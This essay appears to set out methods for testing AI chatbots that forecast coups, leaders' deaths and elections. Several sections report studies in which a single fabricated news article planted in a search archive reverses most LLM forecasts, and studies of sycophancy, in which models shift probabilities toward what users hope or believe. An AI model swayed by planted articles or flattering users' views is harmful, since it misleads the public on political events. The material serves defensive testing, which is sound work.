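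> There is roughly a one in ten chance of a coup attempt in Karvia in the next 12 months, and about a one in twenty chance that a coup removes the president. This covers open, illegal attempts by soldiers or officials to remove him, but not mass protests or a rebellion. Karvia has had one attempt in 50 years, or about 2% a year, which is close to the recent worldwide rate. My estimate is higher because the president dismissed the head of the army last week and replaced several commanders. Nobody knows exactly how much that matters, and reasonable assumptions give anything from 6% to 17%. More of the risk may fall in the next few weeks than later in the year, and an agreement between the president and the army would lower it. I haven't counted online claims that a second group of officers is plotting, because I found no independent confirmation.

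A resident can use a coup probability to decide whether to store food or renew a passport. The answer gives the country's base rate and the time window, so the user can see where the number came from. It doesn't mention which military units the plotters would need.

The third user asks whether Tomas Odran, the 84-year-old president of another invented country, will die in office:

> President Odran has roughly a 9% chance of dying in office in the next 12 months, assuming he doesn't leave office first. The country's life table gives a man of his age about a 10% chance of dying within a year. He keeps a full public schedule, which suggests he is healthier than average, so the true figure could be nearer 7%. Some websites claim he has heart disease, but no doctor or official has confirmed this, so I've given it little weight. A confirmed serious illness would raise the estimate considerably.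 If he died, the speaker of parliament would become acting president and there would be an election within 90 days.

The estimate includes the small average risk of assassination for leaders, but nothing about Odran's guards or movements. If the user then asked for Odran's chance of being killed at next month's parade, the model should decline. The answer's last sentence, about the succession, is probably more useful to most people than the percentage. If the country were at war, the answer would also need a warning that the estimate leaves out the risk of an attack by a foreign army.

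### Thin markets and planted pages

When a model relies on a market price, someone can change its answer by trading. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long such a change lasts in 817 markets on Manifold, where people mostly bet with play money. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 points in about a third of the markets and lower it by 5 points in another third, and left the rest alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Prices recovered faster in markets with more trading, and apparently where Metaculus had a forecast for the same question. These markets had only 27 traders on average, so a presidential election market with millions of dollars at stake should be much harder to move.

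Averaging the price over the past week would miss most of a change that lasts this long. It is better for the model to compare the price with its own independent estimate and look for the reason if the two differ by a lot. When it quotes a small market, it should also give the number of traders or the amount of money involved.

People might also try to move market prices with false information. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) describes a fake-poll stunt that may not have been an attempt to rig the markets, but came amid growing concern about other attempts before the midterms.

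Fabricated news can directly change a model's forecast. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, gave four current models a single invented article along with genuine news and asked them questions from prediction markets. Among forecasts that had contradicted the invented article, it reversed 88% on political questions and 51% on sport. Across all subjects, the invented article changed 52% of forecasts, while a genuine article in the same position changed only 17%, so the models weren't just reacting to an additional article.

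More thorough research made the problem worse. Zhang and Stadie put the article in a news archive and let each system do its own search. On political questions, a simple system found the article in 33% of runs, and 31% of opposing forecasts then switched sides. Their copies of two leading forecasting systems found it in 97% to 98% of runs, and 63% and 74% of opposing forecasts then switched. The archive held only a few thousand passages, which may make a fake easier to find than it would be on the open web. But *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) used an archive of 17.4 million articles, and searches still found the planted ones 84% of the time.

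Asking the model to spot fakes doesn't help much. Zhang and Stadie found that models called 98% of the invented articles fake, but also 46% of the genuine ones. In Lu and Zhang's tests, small models changed their forecasts by about the same amount whether an article was labelled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure website. When Zhang and Stadie supplied two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions, the models still gave confident forecasts.

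One defence against fake articles is to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. In Lu and Zhang's tests this removed nearly all the effect of a single fake, but it fails when most of the articles are fake. Zhang and Stadie combined a similar method with a filter for suspicious articles. This stopped small attacks but not larger ones, discarded 39% of the genuine news, and changed 29% of the system's decisions when there was no attack.

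An easier test is to leave out each source in turn and see how much the forecast changes. Suppose the model puts the chance of a coup attempt in Karvia at 40% with a report of troops near the palace and 9% without it. The model should then look for a second report with its own evidence. If it finds none, it should keep the estimate close to 9% and say that the first report is unconfirmed.

A system can have a good accuracy record and still be swayed by invented articles. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, forecasts became more accurate when the invented article pointed to the correct outcome and less accurate when it didn't, so average accuracy hardly changed. A company should test for this weakness directly by adding invented articles to a private copy of its search index and counting how often the predicted outcome changes.

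### False precision and stale news

Asking the same question ten times in new conversations shows how precise an answer can be. Suppose the answers are 68, 74, 71, 65, 77, 70, 72, 66, 75 and 72%. The average is 71% and the standard deviation is about 4 points, so the model should say "about 70%". If one user got 65% and a friend got 77%, they might think the gap reflected something about the race, when it was only chance. For rare events, rounding to the nearest 5% would turn 2% into zero, so "about one in fifty" is better.

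The size of this spread varies a lot between systems. Lu and Zhang repeated forecasts with small models and found an average change of 6 points, with 12% of forecasts crossing 50%. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) repeated 6,075 business forecasts three times each and found that differences between the cases accounted for about 96% of the variance and repetition for very little. Even perfect agreement across runs wouldn't show that the number was right, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

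The same test should include reworded questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out the basic rules, including that two wordings of one question should get the same probability. The probabilities given for "Will Torvald win?" and "Will Norland elect Torvald?" should therefore differ by no more than those given when either question is asked twice.

Stale information is a separate problem, because an outdated model can still be very consistent. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 6% of English answers to general questions about voting were outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 midterms as 4 November instead of 3 November. A company can test for this by checking whether the model's forecasts reflect important changes in races from the past two days, such as a candidate withdrawing.

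Every forecast should state the date it was made and the date of the newest evidence. The dates also let someone who sees a screenshot weeks later tell how old the forecast is. If the search tool fails, the model should say so and not present an estimate from its training data as current.

### Agreement with the user's hopes

Models often shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average.

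*BASIL* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. The tester asks for a probability with no opinion in the question, then adds that somebody else expects the event, and then that the user expects it. The middle step is needed because another person's belief can be evidence. Suppose the model gives Torvald a 60% chance with no opinion, 63% when an unnamed person expects her to win and 72% when the user does. The model has no good reason for the rise from 63% to 72%, which comes from whose opinion it is.

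Adding "I hope Torvald wins" to the question is an even simpler test. A hope is not evidence about the result, so supporters of Torvald and Hask should get the same number. Testers should also try less direct clues to a user's politics, since Cen and colleagues found that all the models they tested changed their election answers to some degree when users mentioned details such as being a Democrat. Those models date from 2024, but current chatbots often remember earlier conversations, which gives them more clues. CyberScoop reports concern that this could lead chatbots to give each user a different, flattering answer.

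According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models move towards a claim in the prompt whether or not the user believes it, and side with a supposedly reliable source more often than with the user. Sycophancy and a tendency to believe planted articles may therefore be partly the same problem.

Companies can avoid much of the conversation's influence on a forecast by having a separate copy of the model, given only the question and the evidence, produce the number. The chatbot would then explain that number to the user. In a related suggestion, Cen told Fortune (2025) that chatbots should start with a fairly generic answer to political questions and add detail as the conversation goes on. The company could also store each day's number and give it to everyone who asks the same question, which would let outsiders check its record. But then one mistake would reach every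 user, and officers in a divided army would know that their colleagues were seeing the same figure. Storing numbers is therefore a good idea for elections but more doubtful for coups.

### Treating the parties alike

A company should check whether its model answers for every candidate and whether it uses the same reasoning for each. In the 2024 data that Parikh and colleagues analysed, Claude 3 Haiku estimated how favourably voters would see Donald Trump but refused to do the same for Kamala Harris. All nine model set-ups that answered for Harris overestimated her favourability, and the median was roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls. The errors for Trump were smaller. Internet access didn't consistently fix the problem.

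Comparing refusal rates between candidates shows whether the model refuses more often for one than for another. A tester can check the reasoning by giving the model an invented race with polls, past results and two candidates, then swapping the party names and changing nothing else. If the model gives a Democrat with a 3-point lead a 75% chance of winning and a Republican with the same lead 69%, the party name changed the estimate by 6 percentage points.

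A single pair of answers is weak evidence. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, a tester needs about 28 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. The tester should also vary the invented races, so that the result doesn't depend on one set of polls.

Swapping the names in a real race is less informative than in an invented one, because real candidates have different chances. Even in an invented race, a change in the probability after the swap isn't always bias. The model might be correcting for past polling errors that favoured one party. Its answer should then include that correction, and the company can decide whether it is justified.

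### Making the chances add up

Suppose a model estimates each of three candidates' chances of winning an election separately, and gives 56%, 36% and 20%. These add up to 112% instead of 100%. Dividing each figure by 1.12 corrects the total and gives 50%, 32% and 18%, which changes the favourite from more likely than not to win to having an even chance.

Another method is to subtract the same amount from each candidate's probability, which gives 52%, 32% and 16%. Division is usually safer because subtracting 4 points from a candidate with a 3% chance would give a negative probability. Neither method gives the right answer if the model has left out a candidate.

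Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1 often gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. They asked it separately about events and their opposites, such as a candidate winning and not winning. Assuming their error measure is the average squared gap, as its name suggests, the two answers typically missed 100% by around 22 points, and answers about sets of three or more outcomes missed it by around 47. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive outcomes reliably. One possible explanation is that models can give probabilities that add up when one question lists all the outcomes, but not when each outcome is asked about separately. Chatbot users often ask about one outcome at a time, and two people who ask about different candidates won't see that their answers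 conflict.

When Yuan and colleagues showed a model conflicting forecasts and told it to fix them, the numbers became consistent but the Brier score got 4% worse. A purely mathematical adjustment also made them consistent and improved the score by 2.8%. Averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%, although many of the contradictions remained. The best method was a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together, which improved the score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. A company without such a model could reasonably ask about all the candidates at once, average several runs and then divide each candidate's average by the total.

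A company has to repeat all these tests when its chatbot changes. During the 2024 campaign, Cen and colleagues saw gradual and sudden changes in how models answered election questions, and some of the changes didn't match any update the companies had announced.
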